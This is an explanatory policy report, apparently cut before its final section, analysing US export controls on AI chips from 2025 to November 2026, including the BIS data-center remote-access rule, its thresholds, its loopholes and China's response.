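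BIS reasoned that a Chinese chip powerful enough to be classified under 3A090 had probably been designed with US software or made with equipment based on US technology. The foreign direct product rule would then apply, and sending the design to the factory and the finished chips back would probably have required licenses. Without those licenses, making the chip likely involved a violation, so anyone who used it knowing this could breach General Prohibition 10. BIS applied this presumption to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and said the list was not exhaustive.

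Before doing anything with such a chip, companies were supposed to confirm with their supplier that BIS had authorized both steps. BIS said it would not act against anyone who obtained a chip solely to analyze its capabilities. Other users could face fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges.

BIS softened its message within days. Its original press release said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. The law firm Akin noted an updated press release on May 16 in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), and the version on BIS's website mentions only "the risks of using" such chips.

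In the guidance, BIS told companies to check before taking "any action with respect to" a covered chip. Woolf said this phrase was open to different legal interpretations. Many companies that sell ordinary, uncontrolled products also cannot easily tell whether a transaction involves Chinese AI chips.

### Why guidance binds less than a regulation

BIS issued these warnings as guidance and did not add them to the EAR. Guidance explains how an agency interprets existing duties but cannot create new ones, so an exporter did not break the law merely by skipping a recommended site visit. To penalize the exporter, BIS would have had to show that the exporter violated the regulations themselves, for example by shipping chips without a license when it knew of a forbidden use.

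Companies still could not safely ignore the guidance. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* explained that all three documents depended on the EAR's broad definition of knowledge. Once BIS had publicly described a warning sign, an exporter that saw it would struggle to claim ignorance. Morrison Foerster added that BIS could treat poor checks and unresolved red flags as aggravating factors in an enforcement case.

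### A harmful rule removed, or a gap left open

Supporters of the withdrawal thought that the AI Diffusion Rule restricted too many friendly countries and would have sent their business to foreign competitors. There was good evidence for the diplomatic part of this argument, since the European Commission and Poland had already protested. The commercial harm was still a prediction, because most of the requirements had not yet applied, and BIS did not estimate their cost in its announcement. The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* described an opportunity for countries outside the allied group to negotiate better access to chips.

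A commentator in the National Law Review argued that, once BIS formally rescinded the rule, no US export control would restrict providing cloud computing. A company that had lawfully obtained chips could then rent them out for AI development in China. This was slightly too strong, because the catch-all controls still covered weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, but it was largely correct for commercial AI. The AI Diffusion Rule had not banned such rentals in general either, although it did restrict many cloud providers from training the most advanced models for Chinese customers.

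The withdrawal also meant that BIS would still have no license application to review when an unfamiliar company in Malaysia placed a large order. The seller, rather than BIS, generally had to judge the buyer, and it relied largely on information the buyer supplied. Smugglers had a reason to prepare plausible answers, because a seller that wanted the business had an incentive to accept them.

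## The eighteen months without a replacement rule

BIS aimed to propose a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule by August 2025, according to the Unified Agenda, the US government's list of planned regulations. The law firm Baker Botts noted in September that the date had passed. In an agenda entry quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS described the planned replacement as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying US AI technology abroad. BIS had still not published a replacement by mid-November 2026. In the meantime, the administration made chip deals with individual governments, and BIS changed or clarified its policy one piece at a time.

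### Chip sales to China

The first of these changes loosened the controls. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let China buy Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chips, Reuters reported (Alper and Nellis, 2026). BIS wrote this into the EAR with a final rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. Previously, BIS reviewed license applications for these exports with a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with its memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

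BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has larger and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is also about 15,800. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests that BIS set the limit just high enough to include it. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is far above the limit.

Case-by-case review is available only for chips that were already on sale in the United States, and the exporter has to meet several conditions, including a cap on volume. For each product, the total computing power exported to China and Macau can be at most 50% of the total that US customers have received since its launch. If US customers had received 600,000 H200s, for example, at most 300,000 could go to China and Macau. Nvidia could not use this route for a chip made only for China, as the A800 and H800 were, because a chip with no US sales would have an allowance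 of zero.

The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any US orders or divert factory capacity from chips for US customers. This could be hard to prove because TSMC makes advanced chips for many companies, and an exporter cannot see all of the other companies' orders.

Before the chips leave the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that they match the specifications in the application. It can test a sample from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. BIS kept its presumption of denial for shipments to China from anywhere else.

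Other conditions concern people who would use the chips remotely. The applicant must list any cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The buyer must screen its customers and keep out military and intelligence users. If it rents out the chips, it cannot pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

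BIS was already asking about remote users in January 2026, but only for chips going to China. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. As a result, a Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data center in Shanghai might get a license, but BIS would normally refuse one if the company wanted the same chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia. If the company instead rented them from a Malaysian cloud provider, BIS generally didn't require anyone to get a license unless they knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

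BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026), officials also discussed a cap for each Chinese company that would have counted AMD's comparable chips. A company that reached the cap would have had about 1.2 billion TPP, one and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to all of Poland for three years.

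The rule had little practical effect in its first months. Alper and Nellis wrote in early March that the security requirements were holding up shipments and might deter China from buying. By mid-June US regulators had approved sales to some Chinese companies, but Chinese authorities had not allowed AI companies there to buy, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

### The worldwide licensing draft of March 2026

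BIS came closest to a true replacement in early 2026, when it drafted a rule that would again have required licenses for AI chips almost everywhere. It sent the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews important regulations before agencies publish them. OIRA listed the draft on February 26 under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation".

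Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Alper and Nellis saw a document that tied the conditions to the number of chips:

| Size of the installation | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them from joining a larger cluster |
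| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possibly visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Possibly foreign investment in US AI data centers, or security guarantees |

The draft was looser than the AI Diffusion Rule in some ways and stricter in others. It had no fixed group of middle-tier countries, so Poland could have hoped for the same treatment as Germany. But close allies would have lost their broad exemption. A German company could have bought 50,000 chips for a data center in Frankfurt after signing a certificate under the AI Diffusion Rule, whereas the draft would have required the German government to give assurances first. The draft did not mention model weights.

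The possible investment requirement was the biggest departure from the Biden administration's approach. The Trump administration had already made deals to send chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and both countries had agreed to invest in the United States. The Commerce Department confirmed on March 5 that officials were discussing how to formalize that approach. It also promised not to return to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

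Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden who now works at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought the draft could help the government stop chips from reaching China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he considered the license requirements "overly broad" and worried that the administration would use them as leverage in negotiations with allies. His concern seems reasonable, because investing in an American data center doesn't stop anyone from smuggling chips out of a foreign one.

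The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13. In Freifeld's (2026) Reuters report, a US official said the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft", while a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. The government gave no reason in the public record. The entry on the Office of Management and Budget's website showed only that the review had ended and the department had withdrawn the measure (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

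Official records show that BIS did not adopt the draft, although some websites describe it as if it had. One record is the OIRA entry. Another is GAO's May decision, in which GAO wrote that it knew of no completed step to rescind or replace the AI Diffusion Rule. BTW Media pointed out that the Unified Agenda still listed the replacement as a project after the withdrawal, but this shows only that BIS planned to finish it.

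A similarly named program may have added to the confusion. On March 16, three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program. Fudan University stresses in its analysis that the program was a separate initiative, not the next stage of the BIS draft.

BIS probably also could not have handled worldwide licensing at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) described licensing delays, staff departures and a lack of policy direction at the agency in April. A license requirement for nearly every country would have added to the backlog, unless the draft's exemptions had removed most of the small orders.

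### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

On May 31, 2026, BIS posted a one-page statement, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that the 2023 headquarters test still applied. Exporters therefore still needed a license to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS issued the statement because people had started asking whether it was still enforcing this requirement.

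When BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied to the most advanced chips. That requirement was in a section of the EAR on end uses and end users, and it originally covered all advanced computing items. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS removed the most advanced chips from that section because the new worldwide license requirement made the older one redundant for them.

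Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wanted to sell B200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia in early 2026. The only provision that clearly required a license for this sale was part of the rule BIS had said it would not enforce. Baker McKenzie (2026) explained that the requirement for less powerful chips had stayed in the older section. On a literal reading, the server maker needed a license to sell the subsidiary weaker chips but not the most powerful ones.

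BIS replied that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy had never covered it. But Hawkins's Bloomberg article *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* reported that at least some officials thought the May 2025 decisions had made such sales legal until BIS posted its statement. An anonymous BIS official insisted that the loophole had never existed and that any unlicensed sales would have violated export controls.

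Officials were reacting to an anonymous memo dated May 29, "The floodgates have quietly opened", which had spread quickly through the government. The memo said that the United States now effectively had no restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. It also said, without offering evidence, that BIS had confirmed the loophole to a company in a written advisory opinion that spring. The BIS official called this false. When Hawkins asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

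BIS had some good evidence for its position. In the January 2026 rule, it wrote that it was maintaining its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which would have made little sense if it thought they needed no license. Some exporters had also kept applying for licenses, for instance to send Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. But BIS had announced the non-enforcement policy in May 2025 without an exception for these buyers, and it took more than a year to state one clearly.

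The claim that the sales were legal is probably too strong, since the published text required a license throughout. But a seller that shipped without one could have cited the press release in its defense, as could the supplier of the hypothetical cloud company in Warsaw.

BIS also seemed to allow that some companies might have shipped chips without a license. It said that "bona fide operators" of data centers could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, if they were otherwise following the rules. Baker McKenzie read this as relief from General Prohibition 10 for operators that might have obtained chips without the necessary license, and noted that BIS had not defined "bona fide". In June, BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the statement also covered servers and other products containing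 the chips.

It is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought this way, if any. Tom's Hardware (2026) relayed a claim of hundreds of thousands, while Hawkins could not establish that any sales took place. Nvidia dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said its partners had always behaved as though it did not exist. Nvidia and AMD also faced their own restrictions on selling to Chinese customers anywhere, so the loophole mattered mainly for the companies that build their chips into servers. Those companies still accounted for a large part of the market, since most AI chips are sold in servers.

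Hawkins described a second possible loophole, in the foundry rule of January 2025. BIS wrote that rule after TSMC made millions of processors for a customer that passed them to Huawei. It requires chip factories to investigate whose advanced chips they are making. Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, argued that the foundry rule depended on the worldwide license requirement for its legal force. If BIS was not enforcing that requirement, a company such as Tencent could arguably have hired TSMC to make advanced chips that Tencent had designed. BIS denied this too, but did not address it in the May 31 statement.

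John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised BIS for closing the loophole. But Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, criticized the administration for policies that might have let the best American chips reach Chinese companies. The administration had twice drafted rules that would have settled both questions, according to Hawkins, but issued neither.

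### Bills on remote access

The May 31 statement covered Chinese companies that bought chips abroad, but not those that rented them. Several members of Congress thought BIS needed new legal powers to restrict renting. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers of items. When an engineer in Beijing runs a program on a server in Malaysia, the server does not move or change hands, so it is hard to call this an export of its chips.

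Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) in April 2025 to fill this gap. According to another Baker McKenzie (2026) analysis, the bill would let BIS apply export controls to remote access if the use of an item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require a license for the access itself, even if no one shipped any chips.

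The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill that Senator David McCormick had introduced in December. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

In June 2026, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said that adversaries should not be able to get around export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". But reporting would be voluntary, so the system would depend on providers reporting their own customers, some of which might be very profitable.

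BIS therefore wrote the November 2026 rule under its existing powers. The rule regulates the chips that a data center receives or uses to serve Chinese companies, so BIS does not have to treat each customer's remote session as an export.

### How the November 2026 rule came about

By November 2026, policymakers were concerned that Chinese companies were renting computing power in Southeast Asian data centers, which was generally lawful, and that some operators might also be illegally sending chips on to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, raised both concerns. It provided Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, and US authorities were investigating it for possible export violations. Singapore's government had also looked into whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia.

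The renting is better established than the diversion, because it was part of Megaspeed's ordinary business. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the company only as suspected of diverting chips. The case still helps explain why BIS dealt with remote access and physical diversion in the same rule. A data center with real Chinese customers has a plausible reason to order large numbers of chips, and an exporter may struggle to tell whether all the chips stay there.

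The case also drew scrutiny to Nvidia, which had sold chips to Megaspeed until June 2025. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before BIS issued the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who had led Megaspeed. NPR reported that Nvidia reinstated him on November 23.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, Commerce replied that it had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the case.

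President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. He suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The United States and China had a fragile trade truce, and Trump left for Asia on November 16, the day the rule became public. He expected to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, for the third time that year.

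If officials had delayed restrictions to protect relations with China, this was an awkward time to announce new ones. Domestic pressure probably explains the timing better. A few days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested the rule could help the department answer its critics. The administration could also have wanted something to bargain with in the talks, but there is no public evidence of this.

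In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that two other bodies had directed the work and written the text: the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. This was unusual because BIS normally presents its rules as its own, although other agencies often help shape export controls. BIS did not explain why it credited others this time. Given the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick, it may have been distancing itself from the rule, or the White House may have wanted to show that it had taken charge.

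The rule's legal force does not depend on who drafted it, because the Commerce Department issued it under its own authority. The unusual authorship could still matter in practice because BIS, which has to decide the license applications, answer exporters' questions and consider the public comments, may need to ask the Treasury or the White House what the drafters meant.

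## The license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could usually rent them in another country without anyone needing a license. BIS restricted this in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A seller now needs a license to send AI chips to a foreign data center if the seller knows that the data center will supply more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

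### Why BIS regulates the chips and not the rental

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion (a written answer to a question about how the EAR apply) on cloud computing. BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also did not count foreigners' use of a program on a US server as an export if they could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

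This mattered for AI because a company that rents 5,000 chips for a year can train much the same models as one that owns them.

Congress had not passed the Remote Access Security Act, so BIS used an end-use control instead of treating remote chip rentals as exports. Sending a chip to a data center in Malaysia is plainly an export or reexport, and BIS required a license for it when the chip would be used to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Wiley concluded that BIS had considerably narrowed its earlier position but not completely reversed it.

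As a result, whoever sends the chips to the data center or later changes their use must get the license, and the Chinese customer does not need one to log in.

### What triggers the requirement

The requirement covers nearly all advanced computing items and related software and technology. It includes the less powerful chips in 3A090.b, so a data center cannot avoid the requirement by buying chips just below the top category. Morrison Foerster lists one exclusion, high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in 3A090 but cannot run a model by itself.

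The requirement applies only if the sender has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, of how the data center will use the chips. The EAR count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a server maker cannot ignore that its buyer advertises large clusters to Chinese AI developers. But a seller that had no reason to expect Chinese customers does not violate the requirement if they arrive a year later, and the operator becomes responsible at that point.

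The license requirement covers customers that meet the headquarters test, wherever they operate. Volvo Cars, for example, is based in Sweden, but its majority owner, Geely, is based in China. Volvo would therefore probably count as a Chinese company if it rented chips from a data center in Stockholm.

A data center can serve these customers directly or indirectly. If an operator in Norway rents chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a company in Shenzhen, the computing power still counts. BIS also wrote that the access can be "to or for" such a company, which probably includes cases where an operator runs a training job itself and hands over the finished model.

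The final condition is quantity. The data center must supply these customers with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which BIS calls a "significant" volume. Dividing by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

Nvidia sells many chips of the B200's generation in racks of 72, so an operator would cross the threshold when it rented out a fifth rack.

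This is a small cluster by the standards of leading AI developers. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights, would take 760 H100s more than ten years. But a company willing to wait can still do serious work below the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. H800s compute as fast as H100s, so 760 of them would have needed about five months.

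### How the quantities add up

The threshold depends on how much computing power Chinese customers receive, not on the size of the data center. An operator that has 50,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to Chinese companies is below the threshold.

Once a data center provides access above the threshold, the license requirement applies to chips shipped there even if the Chinese customers will not use them. A shipment meant entirely for a local hospital could therefore need a license. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider serving their Chinese customers separately.

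BIS also adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough, even if the sites are far apart. Large cloud providers often run their sites this way and may have to count Chinese customers across a region or the world. A small company with two unconnected data centers can count each one separately.

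It is less clear whether to count several small customers together. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in others. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same site. Their combined total is about 15.8 million TPP, but none comes close to the threshold alone. A cautious operator would add them together, since BIS calls the threshold an "aggregate". It would help if BIS settled this after the comment period.

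### A data center in Osaka

A hypothetical Japanese cloud company shows how an operator might cross the threshold. Exporters generally don't need a license to send chips to Japan, so whether they need one here depends only on who will use the chips.

The company has 2,000 H100s in Osaka and rents 500 of them to a Chinese video game developer. Those 500 chips have a total TPP of 7.9 million, so nobody needs a license.

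The developer then asks for more computing power, so the cloud company orders 300 B200s and plans to let the developer use 150 of them. This would add 5.4 million TPP and bring the developer's total to 13.3 million. If the server maker knows about this plan, it needs a license for all 300 chips before shipping them, because they are all going to the same data center.

Instead of buying more chips, the cloud company might reassign 300 of its existing H100s from Japanese customers to the developer. The developer would then have 800, or about 12.6 million TPP. The cloud company itself would need a license, even though the chips stay in the same building, because it would have changed what they are used for.

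The company could also supply the extra 300 H100s from a second site in Tokyo. If the two sites work as one system, the total is again 12.6 million TPP. If they operate independently, Osaka supplies 7.9 million and Tokyo 4.7 million, and the company needs no license.

### Later changes of use and foreign-made systems

The license requirement also applies when a cloud company reassigns its own chips, which matters a lot in practice because many data centers already hold large numbers of them. Otherwise, an operator could stock its data center with chips for local customers and switch to Chinese customers after the last delivery. BIS therefore requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license, even if they had no part in the original export, for example because they bought the data center secondhand.

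The legal basis seems fairly solid, because the Export Control Reform Act itself counts a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer. An operator could reply that its chips' end use is still cloud computing and only the customer has changed. BIS has tried to prevent this argument by defining service to Chinese companies above the threshold as a separate end use.

In section 744.24, BIS also removed the "de minimis" exemption for foreign-made products. Normally, a foreign product that contains controlled US parts is outside the EAR if those parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for some destinations. Without this exemption, a Korean company that builds US chips into a larger computing system cannot avoid the controls on the grounds that the chips account for only a fifth of the price. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision and notes that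 companies lose the exemption if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the restricted use. Resellers therefore have a strong reason to ask what the other companies in the chain know.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online store or social media app shows each user. It said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the access must be exclusively for recommender systems and is subject to reporting requirements.

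The exemption could cover a lot of computing power, since Chinese internet companies have hundreds of millions of users and constantly make recommendations for them. It also lets foreign data centers keep some of their largest commercial customers.

Other civilian work has no similar exemption. A Chinese carmaker that tests driving software on 1,000 H100s in Germany falls under the requirement, as does a Chinese company that uses the same number of chips to run a customer service chatbot for users in Indonesia. BIS's policy statement of May 2025 covered only training, but section 744.24 also applies to running finished models.

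### How BIS will review applications

BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on sales, because it normally refuses to let a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buy the same chips. The Osaka cloud company might get a license to rent 800 H100s to the game developer, while BIS would probably refuse to let the developer buy them for its own data center in Osaka.

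There is a reasonable argument for treating remote access differently from chip exports. An operator that keeps the chips can monitor how a customer uses them and cut off access, and the customer cannot ship them to China. But cutting off access does not undo the harm if the customer has already trained a model and downloaded the weights.

Case-by-case review also gives the administration a lot of discretion. It could approve most commercial requests when relations with China are good and refuse them during a dispute, without changing the regulation. Operators may therefore find it hard to sign long contracts with Chinese customers.

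### Checking who owns the customer

BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This check is broader than the headquarters test. A Singaporean startup with a Chinese investor holding 20% would not necessarily count as a Chinese company, but the operator should still identify the investor and check whether it controls the startup.

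Some of these checks resemble the customer screening in BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, which Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes. Under section 744.24, operators far from China need to do similar work, even if they have never applied for a US export license.

An operator may have to trace a customer's ownership through several layers. A customer in Dubai might belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a fund in Hong Kong. Each company could be legitimate and still refuse to share its list of shareholders. The operator would then have to decide whether the refusal is a red flag or an ordinary wish for privacy.

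### Data centers that already have Chinese customers

A data center operator that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule's publication has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to obtain a license if it wants to continue. A separate 30-day provision covers certain shipments already on their way.

The deadline for existing data centers is tight because operators must have received the license by then, not just applied for it, and BIS had a licensing backlog in the spring. The comment period ends on January 19, which leaves BIS only four weeks before the deadline to correct any problems with the threshold.

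An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual, since a company that breaks an export rule normally risks fines or criminal charges. BIS probably chose it because it is hard to identify a new transaction that legally requires a license when an operator installed its chips in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since. Such an operator is not exporting anything or changing the chips' end use, but BIS can still restrict its future supply of chips. That may persuade an operator that wants to expand, but it matters less to one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

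### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS also made claims about the legal status of data center deployments that served Chinese companies before the rule, which Morrison Foerster called "significant but contestable assertions." If those deployments needed licenses, operators and their suppliers could face penalties even if the operators stop serving Chinese customers now.

BIS described section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls", noting that exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for" a company that meets the headquarters test. One could argue from the word "for" that a Malaysian operator already needed a license whenever it bought chips to rent to a Chinese company, even though it kept the chips.

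Wiley, by contrast, says that US export controls did not previously stop data centers from giving remote access to users in countries that could not have received the chips. BIS's record mostly supports this view. When BIS introduced the worldwide headquarters test in October 2023, it asked the public how to deal with Chinese companies' use of cloud services, which suggests that it did not think the test already covered such use. Its May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies would also have made little sense if every large rental already needed a license.

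Ordinary rentals before November 2026 were probably legal unless they had a known link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS would have a better case against an operator that bought chips at a Chinese company's request and gave it exclusive use of them for years, because the operator would look more like a front for the real buyer.

The dispute may take a long time to settle. The Export Control Reform Act shields BIS from most of the usual lawsuits against federal agencies, so a court might consider the question only if the government penalized someone. Operators also cannot rely much on the relief for "bona fide operators" in BIS's statement of May 31, 2026, because BIS gave no timeline for it (Holland & Knight, 2026).

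### Splitting the work between data centers

A Chinese company could try to avoid the requirement by renting from many providers. BIS set the threshold for each data center or linked group of data centers, and there seems to be no limit on what one customer can rent in total. A company could rent 7,000 H100s by taking 700 from each of ten unrelated operators, and each operator would stay below the threshold at about 11.1 million TPP.

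It could not use them as well as 7,000 chips in one building. Training a large model normally requires chips to exchange data constantly, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a data center. Researchers have developed training methods that need less communication, but these add complexity and can reduce efficiency. This disadvantage matters most for the largest training runs. It matters less for running finished models, because each site can answer its own users without contacting the others. Some parts of training also work well across separate sites, such as having a model make thousands of separate attempts at a problem and learn from the best ones.

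BIS might be able to treat the ten sites as linked if the customer connects them so that they operate as a unified whole, although the operators might not know about the connection. The EAR also forbid transactions intended to evade them, but BIS would have to prove that intent, and a company can have ordinary business reasons for using several suppliers. A limit on the total each customer rents would close the gap more directly, but operators would then need to know what their customers were renting from competitors.

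Data centers in the United States are another possible gap. Moving chips from California to Virginia is not an export, and the EAR defines an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. Section 744.24 therefore does not appear to stop a US cloud company from renting 5,000 H100s in Virginia to a Chinese company. BIS may have focused on data centers overseas because US authorities can investigate an American operator much more easily than a foreign one, but a model trained in Virginia could be just as dangerous as one trained in Malaysia.

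### Hidden owners and relocated companies

Chinese companies could also use intermediaries to hide their identity. One might set up a company in Singapore with local directors and log in through a connection that conceals its location, so that it would look like an ordinary Singaporean customer to the operator.

This would be easier for a small customer than for a large one. At $2 per chip per hour, for example, renting 760 H100s costs about $13 million a year. An operator can reasonably ask a new company where that money comes from, and a refusal to answer is a red flag. But the operator has a financial reason to accept a plausible answer, as it did under BIS's earlier guidance on diversion.

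A company might also move its headquarters openly. The online retailer Shein started in China and is now based in Singapore. PDD Holdings, which owns the shopping site Temu, lists its main office in Dublin, though much of its business is in China. Such companies could fall outside the headquarters test if BIS relied on official addresses. If BIS instead looked at where managers make decisions, operators would have to find that out, which is much harder than checking an address.

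### Telling a recommendation system from a chatbot

The exemption for recommender systems depends on what a customer uses the chips for, which the operator may not be able to see. The same H100 can train a recommender system and a language model on the same day. Cloud customers often encrypt their data, and many would object if a provider inspected their programs.

This could be a problem with a company like Alibaba, which runs large online stores and also develops the Qwen language models, so it could use the same cluster for either purpose. Engineers also now build some recommendation systems around language models, so a Chinese company could argue that a general-purpose model it was training would help customers find products.

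The condition of exclusive use partly addresses this objection. A company that also uses the cluster to develop a chatbot should lose the exemption, and a false report would be a specific violation that BIS could punish. But BIS would first have to detect it. BIS could require technical evidence, such as records of how much data the chips exchange, though these patterns may not reliably distinguish a recommendation system from other large models.

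### Whether BIS can enforce it

Remote use is harder to police than smuggling in one respect, because most of the evidence belongs to private companies outside the United States. This evidence consists of contracts, payment records and computer logs, whereas smuggling involves moving physical goods, which can leave shipping records and empty server racks. BIS needs those companies or their governments to cooperate, and the reported staff departures in early 2026 have probably made this harder.

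The threat of an Entity List designation still gives BIS considerable influence because cloud companies need a steady supply of new chips. BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions, new license requirements and Entity List designations among the possible penalties.

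These threats will probably work best on large, established operators, which have other customers to protect. A small company that exists mainly to serve one Chinese client could close after a listing and reopen under another name. The requirement will therefore probably reduce open, large-scale renting more than it reduces deliberate evasion. The effect could still be significant, because much of the earlier renting was done openly by customers who had no reason to hide.

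### China's response

China objected the day after the rule became public. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in normal business between Chinese and foreign companies. The spokesperson said this departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the move "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" at a briefing that day, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026).

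The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit. If the Osaka cloud company rents its own chips to the Chinese game developer, neither company is American and the service takes place entirely outside the United States. The US government claims authority because of the technology in the chips. In its view, the cloud company accepted US conditions when it bought them. But a company that bought its chips in 2024 could not have known that those conditions would include this license requirement.

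The Commerce Ministry did not say what its countermeasures would be. China has strong options. It dominates the processing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it restricted rare earth exports during its trade dispute with the United States in 2025. The ministry also said it hoped to resolve the disagreement through consultation. Stanciuc noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) that the warning came days before a meeting between Xi and Trump, so China had a reason to leave room for a deal.

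## The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

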